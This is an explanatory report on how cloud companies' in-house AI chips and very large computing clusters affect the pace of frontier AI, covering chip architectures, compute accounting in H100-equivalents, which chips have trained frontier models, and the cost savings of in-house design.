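# How cloud companies' own AI chips and very large computing clusters affect the pace of frontier AI

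## Computing power, in-house chips and the question of pace

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, and producing and running them takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The capacity for this arithmetic is called computing power, or compute. It comes from specialised processors, called AI chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide most of this capacity, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now also design AI chips for their own use. These four companies, along with OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and others, are building or filling sites that draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), an announcement from Epoch AI, a research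 institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware. The 2025 figure is enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes.

Many people who follow the industry expect in-house chips and very large clusters to speed up frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and so to bring much more advanced systems sooner. This expectation combines several claims about prices, factories, networks and research, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

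### Chips and clusters

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's models, turns an input into an output by multiplying it by stored numbers, summing the products and passing the sums to the next layer, which repeats the process. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. AI chips are processors built for this work. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

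Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. The speed depends on how precisely the chip stores those numbers. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the speed, and because developers found that models tolerate less precise numbers quite well, the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Cheaper compute means a lower cost per operation, so compute can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the later one, the H100, performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

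The arithmetic units in an AI chip can only work as fast as data reaches them. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory right beside the processor. HBM is also their most expensive component. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit.

An in-house chip is an AI chip that a company designs for its own use, usually with a partner (Broadcom, in the case of Google's TPU). Like Nvidia, the company has an outside factory make the chip.

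A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers split the work among many chips. Each chip handles part of the model or the data, and the chips exchange results repeatedly during training. If the links between them are slow, expensive hardware sits idle. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. The same number of chips spread over twenty cities would not necessarily be able to do this.

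People describe clusters in megawatts about as often as in chips, but converting between the two requires counting more than the chips' own power. The H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts. Epoch AI calculated 1,472 watts per chip for that generation by dividing the reported power capacity of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, by the number of chips it had installed. This figure is higher because it includes servers and networking, though not cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, had 590 megawatts for its computing equipment in March 2026 and about as much computing power as 510,000 H100s.

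### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for three things. The most familiar is training: adjusting the model's numbers, over weeks or months, until it performs well. The size of a training run is the total number of operations, which is simply

chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. To take made-up but realistic numbers, 100,000 H100s with a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can reach the same total with half the chips in twice the time, or with better software that raises utilisation.

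Before and around a final training run, developers run experiments to test new methods, data mixtures or designs, and they don't release the results as products. These experiments use hardware less efficiently than the final run does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* attributes this to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, so a dollar spent on experiments may well buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on the final run.

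Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. It brings in revenue that pays for much of a company's other computing, but it does not by itself improve the next model, so total compute can grow a lot without a matching increase in research. The split varies between companies. On Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, research and development took most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and serving customers took less than a third, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

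### Owners and users

The largest owners of data centres, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Frontier developers are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five developers with the most compute, all US-based. The leading Chinese laboratories would qualify in principle, but the database does not include them yet.

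| Frontier developer | Parent company | Main source of its compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google's own fleet |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Meta's own fleet, with some capacity from cloud companies |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | The company's own Colossus sites near Memphis |
| OpenAI | none | Rents, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | none | Rents, chiefly from Amazon and Google |

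Google and Meta are hyperscalers that also develop frontier models, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft and Amazon have AI laboratories too, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates these as much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. The arrangements keep changing. SpaceX, for example, built its sites for its own models but now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

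The size of a company's chip fleet is a poor measure of its AI laboratory's strength, because a hyperscaler can use its chips in three ways. It can rent them to customers (all hyperscalers do this except Meta, which has no cloud business), give them to its own laboratory, or use them in existing products such as search and ad targeting. Epoch AI says it cannot rank the three uses by size. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says their frontier laboratories probably use less than half of it.

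Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, critical suppliers of compute and direct rivals. They and Microsoft also resell Claude to their own cloud customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic states that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A chip that Google designed for itself may therefore end up training a competitor's model, so in-house chips can affect frontier work at other laboratories as well as the designer's own.

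It is therefore sometimes unclear whose compute a chip should count as. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the chips involved can count as Anthropic's compute or as Amazon's, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the choice as debatable. The term "in-house" is also becoming slightly less accurate, since Epoch AI reports that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

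### Counting compute in H100s

The world's stock of different AI chips is usually added up in H100-equivalents. The unit is based on Nvidia's H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a stock of chips, the number of chips is multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip does not support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

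Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power at 8 bits on the grounds that this format is now common for both inference and training at the major developers. An alternative measure multiplies peak speed by the number of bits, so a chip doing 1,000 units of work per second at 16 bits scores the same as one doing 2,000 at 8 bits. The two measures mostly agree because chips generally double their speed when the bits halve.

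The unit's main weakness is that it relies on the peak speed in a chip's specification, which Epoch AI itself calls an imperfect proxy. If two chips have the same peak speed, but one works constantly while the other spends half its time waiting for data from memory, the second does half as much work and still counts the same. The problem is worst in inference, where a chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory repeatedly to produce each piece of text, and the arithmetic is often not the slow part.

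Comparing chips by computational performance alone is most misleading when they come from different designers. Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computational performance at a third of the price, which suggests that the two were equal value. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls this "only half the story", because it leaves out how well each chip moves data. The same caution applies when comparing a TPU or a Trainium with an Nvidia GPU. Tracking only H100-equivalents would also miss much of the growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks on their own). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, when measured with an index that includes memory and the links between chips.

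Chip counts are also uncertain because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's sales database, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The estimates also count delivered chips, some of which are still waiting for a building or a power connection. H100-equivalents are useful for comparing orders of magnitude and large gaps between companies, but they are a poor guide to which of two similar fleets would finish a given job first.

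### The argument and the rival view

With these terms, the case that in-house chips and very large clusters speed up frontier AI comes down to five premises.

1. In-house design makes compute cheaper. Nvidia earns a high margin on its GPUs, and a company that designs its own chip does not pay that margin.
2. In-house chips add to the world's total supply of compute, instead of merely taking the place of chips that Nvidia would have sold.
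3. Larger clusters permit training runs and research that smaller clusters do not.
4. More compute yields more capable models, both through bigger training runs and through more experiments.
5. Rivalry between the companies raises what each of them spends on compute.

If all five hold, the frontier moves faster than it otherwise would, and advanced AI comes sooner.

The premises depend on each other. Savings on chips advance the frontier only if the company spends them on more compute, rather than paying them out to shareholders, and only if there is more compute to buy. If supply is fixed, a company with cheap chips of its own can outgrow its competitors without the industry as a whole growing any faster. That would change who leads without necessarily changing the pace. Rivalry is limited by supply too, since a bidding war over a fixed number of chips mostly raises their price. The whole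 argument also depends on the claim that compute makes models more capable. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* makes this claim in its broad form, describing compute as essential for large-scale training and also for the experiments that lead to further progress.

People who doubt the conclusion usually grant that compute is important. Their first objection is that a cloud company designing its own chip still has to compete with other chip designers for the same limited manufacturing capacity and memory. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designed it, and most of these chips use memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

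They add that a company gains a cost saving only once. Suppose an in-house chip halves the cost of compute, so the same budget buys twice as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. At that rate, the saving gives the company a nine-month head start, which is still nine months five years later. The company's compute would grow faster year after year only if its cost advantage widened with every new generation of chips.

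The last objection is that algorithmic progress, the discovery of ways to reach the same capability with less compute, may matter as much as chips do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that efficiency will improve fast enough for smaller and cheaper models to quickly match today's frontier. If so, a developer short of chips could still do much to catch up by finding better methods. It is unclear how far this weakens the five premises, though, because developers find better methods largely by running experiments, which take compute.

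## What an in-house AI chip is and what it is used for

How an in-house chip affects the pace of frontier AI depends on what it is used for. Google uses its TPUs to both train and run its Gemini models, while Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's MTIA chips mainly run finished models. The uses differ partly because hardware can favour training or inference (running a finished model), and partly because the companies wanted chips for different purposes.

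### How it differs from a GPU

A GPU is a fairly general processor for parallel arithmetic. Its thousands of small units follow a program, fetch numbers from nearby storage, work on them and write the results back. This design suits graphics and physical simulation as well as neural networks. A chip that only runs neural networks can avoid much of the fetching and writing. The TPU avoids it by using a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data flows in step.

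Each cell of the grid holds one of the model's stored numbers. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right at every tick of the chip's clock. A cell multiplies the passing input by its stored number, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and sends the new sum to the cell below. The finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip therefore reads each input once and, as Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains, doesn't need to return to memory during the calculation. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has grids of 256 by 256 cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A full grid performs 65,536 multiplications per tick, and each input takes part in 256 multiplications as it crosses the grid.

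TPUs differ from GPUs in degree, since Nvidia's recent GPUs also contain matrix units and a TPU needs other circuits for work that doesn't fit the grid. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two of these circuits on the TPU 8t, Google's new training chip. One looks up scattered entries in very large tables. The other, a vector unit, does the smaller operations between matrix multiplications, and Google rebalanced it so that the grid spends less time idle.

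Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, because the chip rereads the model's stored numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Training depends less on bandwidth because the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads those numbers. Google designed the TPU 8i, one of its two new chips, for inference, so it has more bandwidth relative to its computing speed than the other, the TPU 8t. By Gupta and Mugazambi's figures, the TPU 8i can do about 1,200 operations on 4-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, while the TPU 8t can do about 1,900.

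At those ratios, much of the chip's arithmetic capacity can go unused. A byte holds two 4-bit numbers, and each number needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so a single request uses only four operations per byte. A TPU 8t would have to answer about 480 requests at once to keep its grid busy, and a TPU 8i about 290. Long conversations make this worse because the chip also has to read each request's stored context, which other requests usually can't share.

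Microsoft went further in the same direction. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain* reports that the Maia 300 will have 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of the Maia 200 but only 36% more raw compute. A Maia 200 needs about 30 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, while a Maia 300 will need about 16, even though its memory is a third larger.

Amazon's Trainium3SR replaces HBM with SRAM, memory on the processor itself that is much faster but takes up far more area. HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, a summary of a report in The Register, lists 512 gigabytes of SRAM per system and a bandwidth of 41 petabytes per second. That is nearly 60 times the bandwidth of a 144-chip Trainium3 system, with about a fortieth of the memory. Amazon uses the two together, with Trainium3 to process the prompt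 and Trainium3SR to generate the answer. This reportedly raised the speed of Amazon's Ergo model from 400 to 2,200 tokens per second.

Shorter number formats help with arithmetic and memory, but a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Designers therefore give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, so that the sixteen values cover the range the block needs. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and four other companies published a common standard for such formats, called MX. Microsoft's Maia 100 was the first chip to implement it, according to Borkar, who heads hardware for the company's Azure cloud. Maia 300 will also support storage formats of under three bits and convert between formats in hardware. Training tolerates very short formats less well than inference does because it changes the stored numbers in tiny steps, which a 4-bit format would often round away. Developers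 therefore usually keep a more precise copy while training.

The best way to link chips also depends on the work they do. Google connects TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid in which each row closes into a ring. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels halfway around a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This layout works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as they do in much of training. But many recent models send each token to a few of their many specialised sub-networks, which may be on any chip. For this traffic, Google gave the TPU 8i a different network, Boardfly, which has more long-distance links and cuts the longest path between 1,024 chips to seven hops.

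Changing the network can change what a chip is used for, even if the processor stays the same. Google's TPU 8tx combines the training chip's processor with the Boardfly network, which can halve the delay, according to Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google sells the TPU 8tx mainly for inference.

In-house chips need their own software. Developers have written much AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that code doesn't run unchanged on a TPU or a Trainium. A compiler can translate a model written in a common framework such as PyTorch or JAX, but engineers often have to rewrite the routines that take the most time to run, called kernels, to suit the new chip. Google offers a language for writing kernels, but it introduced native PyTorch support for TPUs only in April 2026, as a preview. Guthrie's *Maia 200* lists a compiler, PyTorch support, a low-level language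 and a simulator in Microsoft's software kit.

Porting models to a new chip can take a long time. Jump Trading, a financial firm, tested TPUs for several years before signing a larger contract, and it still does most of its training on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*. A company that designs a chip for its own use has an easier task than one that sells chips, because it only needs to port its own few largest models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, criticises this narrow focus, describing many rival products as "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service".

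### From workload study to data centre

Chip designers start by studying the programs the chip will run. Google works on this with its DeepMind laboratory, and OpenAI supplied the requirements for Jalapeño, its first chip. Designers have to guess what models will look like when the chip arrives, and can guess wrong. Microsoft reportedly designed Maia 100 more for image processing than for generative AI, and Tom's Hardware reports that the chip never ran the company's production AI services at scale.

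The company then decides on the architecture, and a partner usually helps turn it into a layout that a factory can make. Tom's Hardware estimates that Broadcom and Marvell, another American chip designer, together hold about 95% of the market for this work. Marvell has worked on Trainium and Maia. Amazon also has its own design house, Annapurna Labs, which it bought in 2015. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, Google added the Taiwanese firm MediaTek for its eighth-generation TPUs; MediaTek reportedly leads on the TPU 8i, while Broadcom helped design the TPU 8t.

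Engineers simulate the design thoroughly before they send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. Changes become more expensive as tape-out approaches. According to Tom's Hardware, Maia 200 ran about six months late because changes OpenAI requested made the simulations unstable and because members of the chip team left. After tape-out, the factory (TSMC for all the chips discussed here whose maker is public) produces samples, which engineers test with real models. Volume production and advanced packaging follow, and another firm may build the boards and racks. For Jalapeño, Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip* reports that Broadcom handles the chip's implementation and manufacturing and that Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, handles the racks.

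Chip companies publish few dates for the separate stages, but Google describes a new chip as a "multi-year process" in a passage that ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reproduces. The dates that are public mostly concern the later stages:

- Google announced Ironwood in April 2025 and opened a preview to customers that November, seven months later.
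- Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, initially for late 2026 or early 2027. It now expects to put the first systems into production in the second half of 2027, at least a year and a half after the announcement.
- OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they say may be one of the fastest such projects.

OpenAI says it went "from design to production" in nine months, but when it presented the chip in June 2026, it had engineering samples in its laboratories and planned the first deployment for the end of the year. Even at that speed, a chip that a company began designing in late 2026 would be unlikely to reach data centres before early 2028. Repackaging an existing design is quicker. Google's two additions of November 2026 reuse the silicon of the TPU 8t and 8i, and Google plans to offer them in 2027.

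### The main chip lines in late 2026

The table below gives peak speeds in petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ FLOP per second), with the number format in brackets. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 2 petaFLOP per second at 8 bits. Halving a 4-bit figure gives a rough 8-bit equivalent for most of these chips.

| Chip | Status | Main purpose | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) | Generally available | Training and inference | 4.6 (8-bit) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
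| Google TPU 8t | Announced April 2026, not yet on general sale | Large-scale training | 12.6 (4-bit) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | Announced April 2026, not yet on general sale | Inference, reinforcement learning | 10.1 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced November 2026 for 2027 | Confidential inference, small-scale training | Same silicon as TPU 8t | – | – |
| Google TPU 8i Max | Announced November 2026 for 2027 | Inference with long inputs | Twice TPU 8i | – | Twice TPU 8i |
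| Amazon Trainium3 | Generally available | Training and inference | 2.5 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Private preview | Generating text | – | 512 GB of SRAM per system | 41,000 TB/s per system |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Announced, production in second half of 2027 | Training and inference | About 25 (4-bit) | About 288 GB | About 24.5 TB/s |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | In use | Inference | 10 (4-bit), 5 (8-bit) | 216 GB | 7 TB/s |
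| Microsoft Maia 300 | Announced, deployment from 2027 | Inference | About 36% above Maia 200 | 288 GB | 18 TB/s |
| Meta MTIA 400 | Announced March 2026, deployment by 2027 | Inference | 6 (8-bit) | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s |
| Meta MTIA 500 | Announced March 2026, mass deployment in 2027 | Inference | 10 (8-bit) | Up to 512 GB | 27.6 TB/s |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Samples in June 2026, first deployment planned by end of 2026 | Inference | – | – | – |

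The eighth-generation TPU figures come from Google's engineers. Those for Ironwood, Trainium3, Maia 200 and MTIA are second-hand, from Tom's Hardware, and those for Maia 300 are from TechRadar. Tom's Hardware gives the MTIA bandwidths in terabits per second, but that would be implausibly slow for this kind of memory, so they are assumed here to be in terabytes per second. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business promising that Trainium4 will have ten times the 4-bit compute of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. The Trainium4 row is calculated from these multiples, on the assumption that they apply to each chip. A dash marks a figure without a reliable source.

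Today, customers can rent few of the chips with the most impressive figures. In mid-November 2026, Google's product page still listed all four eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available. A company can use a chip internally months before customers can rent it.

Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium processors of all generations by December 2025. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips from generations before the MTIA 400. Microsoft's Maia 200 runs Microsoft 365 Copilot and models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but Nvidia hardware still handles most Copilot-related work, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip In A Bid To Cut Dependence*.

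### Which chips have trained frontier models

A developer's own statement that it trained a model on a chip is much better evidence that the chip is used for training than a large order is, because the buyer may use the chips only for inference. By this standard, the evidence is clearest for Google's TPUs. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), written by the executive in charge of Google's AI infrastructure, lists "training and serving our own Gemini models" among their uses, but doesn't specify which generation trained which model. HeadTopics' *Google Unveils New TPU 8t and TPU 8tx Chips for AI Workloads* says that a cluster of TPU 8t chips trained Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent Google model. If so, Google used the chip for frontier training before its customers could rent one, but the article is a summary that confuses chip names, so it is weak evidence.

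Anthropic states that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, which makes Trainium the other in-house line with a documented part in training a frontier model. The statement does not establish that any one Claude model was trained entirely on in-house chips, and Anthropic may well have given each type a different share of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic at an Amazon site in Indiana by October 2025, and that Anthropic had committed to up to a million TPUs. These figures don't show how much training is done on in-house chips, because Anthropic could be using them to train models, to serve customers or to do both at different hours. For the same reason, OpenAI's deal for two gigawatts of Trainium capacity is not yet evidence that it has trained a GPT model on Trainium.

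Microsoft describes Maia 200 as its first system optimised specifically for inference (Dighe and Levin, 2026, *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*), and it keeps Nvidia and AMD hardware for training. Meta similarly uses its MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, where much of the AI work is choosing which posts and advertisements to show, and trains its frontier models on Nvidia GPUs. Jalapeño is also an inference chip, and in early tests OpenAI used it to run an existing model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark.

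An inference chip can usually do the arithmetic of training, at least in principle. But training also includes a backward pass, in which the chips work out how to adjust each stored number, and they must keep many intermediate results in memory to do this. The chips then have to combine their adjustments before the next step, so a slow link or a failed chip can hold up all the others. Network size is one visible difference between inference and training designs. Microsoft's network can link up to 6,144 Maia 200 chips, according to Lockwood's *Maia 200*, while Google says its network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips.

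Training chips are also riskier to build than inference chips. Tesla spent years developing its Dojo training chip, which had an unusual design with 354 cores, but disbanded the team in August 2025. It now relies on Nvidia for training and focuses its own chip work on inference.

So far, only Google's and Amazon's in-house chips have a documented role in training frontier models. If the other in-house chips speed up frontier AI progress, they have to do it indirectly.

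### How an inference chip can still help training

The usual argument is that an inference chip frees GPUs for other work. Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs and uses half to serve customers and half for research and training. If it then installs enough in-house chips to take over 60% of the serving, it can move 30,000 GPUs to research and training, which increases that fleet from 50,000 to 80,000. The developer can now do 60% more research and training computing without adding any GPUs, even though the in-house chips do no training.

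This depends on demand not growing. If customers' use of the product also grows by 60%, serving them will again take all 50,000 GPUs assigned to that work, and research will have no more GPUs than it had the previous year. The in-house chips may still have helped, because without them the developer would have had to take GPUs from research, turn customers away or buy more hardware. How much they helped depends on whether the supply of chips would have allowed it to buy that hardware.

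To speed up frontier AI, the freed GPUs must also go to a frontier laboratory. When Microsoft moves GPT-5.2 from its GPUs to Maia 200, it may rent the freed GPUs to a bank. Meta has no cloud business, so a GPU that MTIA replaces is more likely to go to its laboratory.

Some freed-up GPUs are poorly suited to a large training run. They may be several years old, or the company may have spread them across many regions to serve users nearby. Scattered GPUs are still useful for small experiments.

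The largest buyers don't seem to be ordering fewer GPUs in response to having their own chips. Meta expanded its Nvidia partnership in February 2026 to cover "millions of AI chips", and Goldstuck reports that Amazon plans to deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs over two years. If a company did cut its GPU orders, it could have nothing left over for research.

Inference chips can contribute more directly to training through reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary text generation, so an inference chip can do it while other chips adjust the model. Google lists reinforcement learning among the purposes of the TPU 8i. Microsoft has a related plan for Maia, whose uses include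 "inference and data generation" for the team that builds its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference* (2026). If a model learns from text that Maia chips produced, those chips have contributed to its training, even though other chips adjusted the model.

A developer that mixes chips in this way has to keep copying the updated model from the training chips to the inference chips. The two types of chip also round numbers slightly differently, so the model that generates the attempts is never quite the same as the one being trained, which can make learning less stable.

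For Microsoft, the indirect effect is probably still small. Evercore ISI analysts estimate that Maia will account for only about 10% of the company's spending on AI chips by the first quarter of 2027, according to TechRadar. The Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, reports that Microsoft has discussed capacity for more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips with TSMC for 2027, with an eventual target of over a million. At 96 chips and 167 kilowatts per rack, 300,000 chips would draw about half a gigawatt. Microsoft has announced "multi-gigawatt" deployments starting in 2027, which would take more than a million chips if they were all Maia 300s. One of its managers says the reported figures understate the programme.

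## What designing a chip in-house saves

Companies design their own chips mainly to pay less for compute, and Google and Amazon appear to have succeeded. Independent estimates suggest that an hour on one of their current chips costs about half as much as an hour on a comparable Nvidia GPU. Most of the difference comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, a saving that can't be repeated with later chips.

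### What goes into the cost

The owner of an AI chip pays for its components, the seller's profit, a share of the design work, servers and networking, a building and electricity. The cost of useful compute is that total divided by the work the chip does, so a cheap chip with low utilisation may not save money.

Epoch AI estimates that, for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Advanced packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor itself stayed at around 13%. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the cost estimates all push it in the same direction, but memory is the largest component cost in either case.

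Nvidia had a gross margin of 75% in the quarter to July 2026, according to TechRadar, so its customers pay about four times what its products cost to make. If this margin and Epoch AI's average breakdown of chip production costs both apply to a single chip, then of every $100 a customer pays, $75 is Nvidia's margin, $16 covers memory, $4 packaging, $3 the processor and $2 everything else.

Estimates from Bernstein, an investment research firm, are consistent with this. Techflie (2025) reports Bernstein's estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion, 39% of which goes to GPUs. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the chip factory's revenue at about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. The factory would therefore receive about 8% of what the buyer pays for GPUs, close to the $7 for packaging and processor above.

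These proportions limit how much a better design can save. Halving the cost of the processor would take less than $2 off the $100. Companies that design their own chips also buy memory from the same three suppliers as Nvidia, and memory is scarce, so they are unlikely to pay much less for it.

Chips designed in-house can use memory more efficiently, though. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium can reach its peak memory bandwidth on small transfers, which they say Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. Amazon also claims that a new number format in Trainium4 makes the stored context of a conversation 3.5 times smaller, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. Even so, the margin is by far the largest saving.

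A company that designs its own chip still pays a margin to its design partner. If the partner sells the chip for twice what it costs to make, the company pays $50 for a chip Nvidia would sell for $100. Broadcom earns a high margin on TPUs (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*), but Nvidia also earns its margin on the surrounding processors, switches and cables. Amazon pays its partners a smaller margin. It buys the components for most Trainium3 chips itself instead of through its partner Alchip, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025).

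Design is a fixed cost, so the design cost per chip falls as volume rises. Suppose a design costs $500 million, an illustrative figure from the website Live in the Future. Spread over the roughly 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in Epoch AI's estimate, it would add about $360 per chip. A company that needed only 20,000 chips would pay $25,000 per chip for design, more than the $17,500 it would save by getting a $35,000 chip at half price. In-house design therefore makes sense mainly for very large buyers.

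The building and its power supply cost about the same whichever chips go inside. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a frontier data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. But hardware wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than buildings. The hardware costs $6 billion a year if spread over five years, and everything else costs $0.9 billion a year if spread over fifteen. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion a year at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware then makes up about 80% of the yearly cost. That hardware includes ordinary processors, networking and storage, so the share for AI chips alone is lower, probably between Bernstein's 39% and this 80%.

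### How TPUs and Trainium compare with Nvidia's chips

The most detailed independent comparisons come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells cost models of AI hardware. It estimates each chip's hourly cost, including purchase and running costs. The table below combines figures from SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* and *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, and from EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia systems that each link 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs.

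| Chip | Who pays | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | A hyperscaler that owns it | $2.31 |
| Nvidia GB200 | A hyperscaler that owns it | $1.86 |
| Google Ironwood | An outside company that buys it | About $1.21 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Not specified | $1.05 |
| Google Ironwood | Google | $1.03 |

The outside buyer's cost is calculated from SemiAnalysis' benchmark results, which depend on whether Google or a customer pays. Google's own cost for Ironwood is 45% below that of a GB200, close to the 44% Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower, which reduces the saving per peak operation to roughly 38%.

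One chip may do more work in an hour than another. SemiAnalysis therefore runs InferenceX, a public benchmark in which different chips serve the same openly available model. It measures how many tokens each chip processes and divides that by the chip's estimated hourly cost.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) contains the first published independent results for Ironwood, comparing it with Nvidia's B200 and B300, Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. When serving many users at 20 tokens per second each, an Ironwood chip processed only about 5% more tokens than either GPU. But it costs less, so an outside buyer would get 50% more tokens per dollar than with a B200 and 96% more than with a B300. At Google's own cost, the advantages were 77% and 130%.

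Ironwood's lead shrinks under other conditions. At 100 tokens per second per user, its cost per token was 19% below the B200's, and at some response times the B200 was cheaper. The tests used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's GPUs keep the lead in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood has no hardware for, though using that format loses some quality. A GB300 system that processes prompts and generates answers on separate groups of chips was about 30% better per dollar at medium response times. Google uses this technique internally but had not finished optimising it for outside customers.

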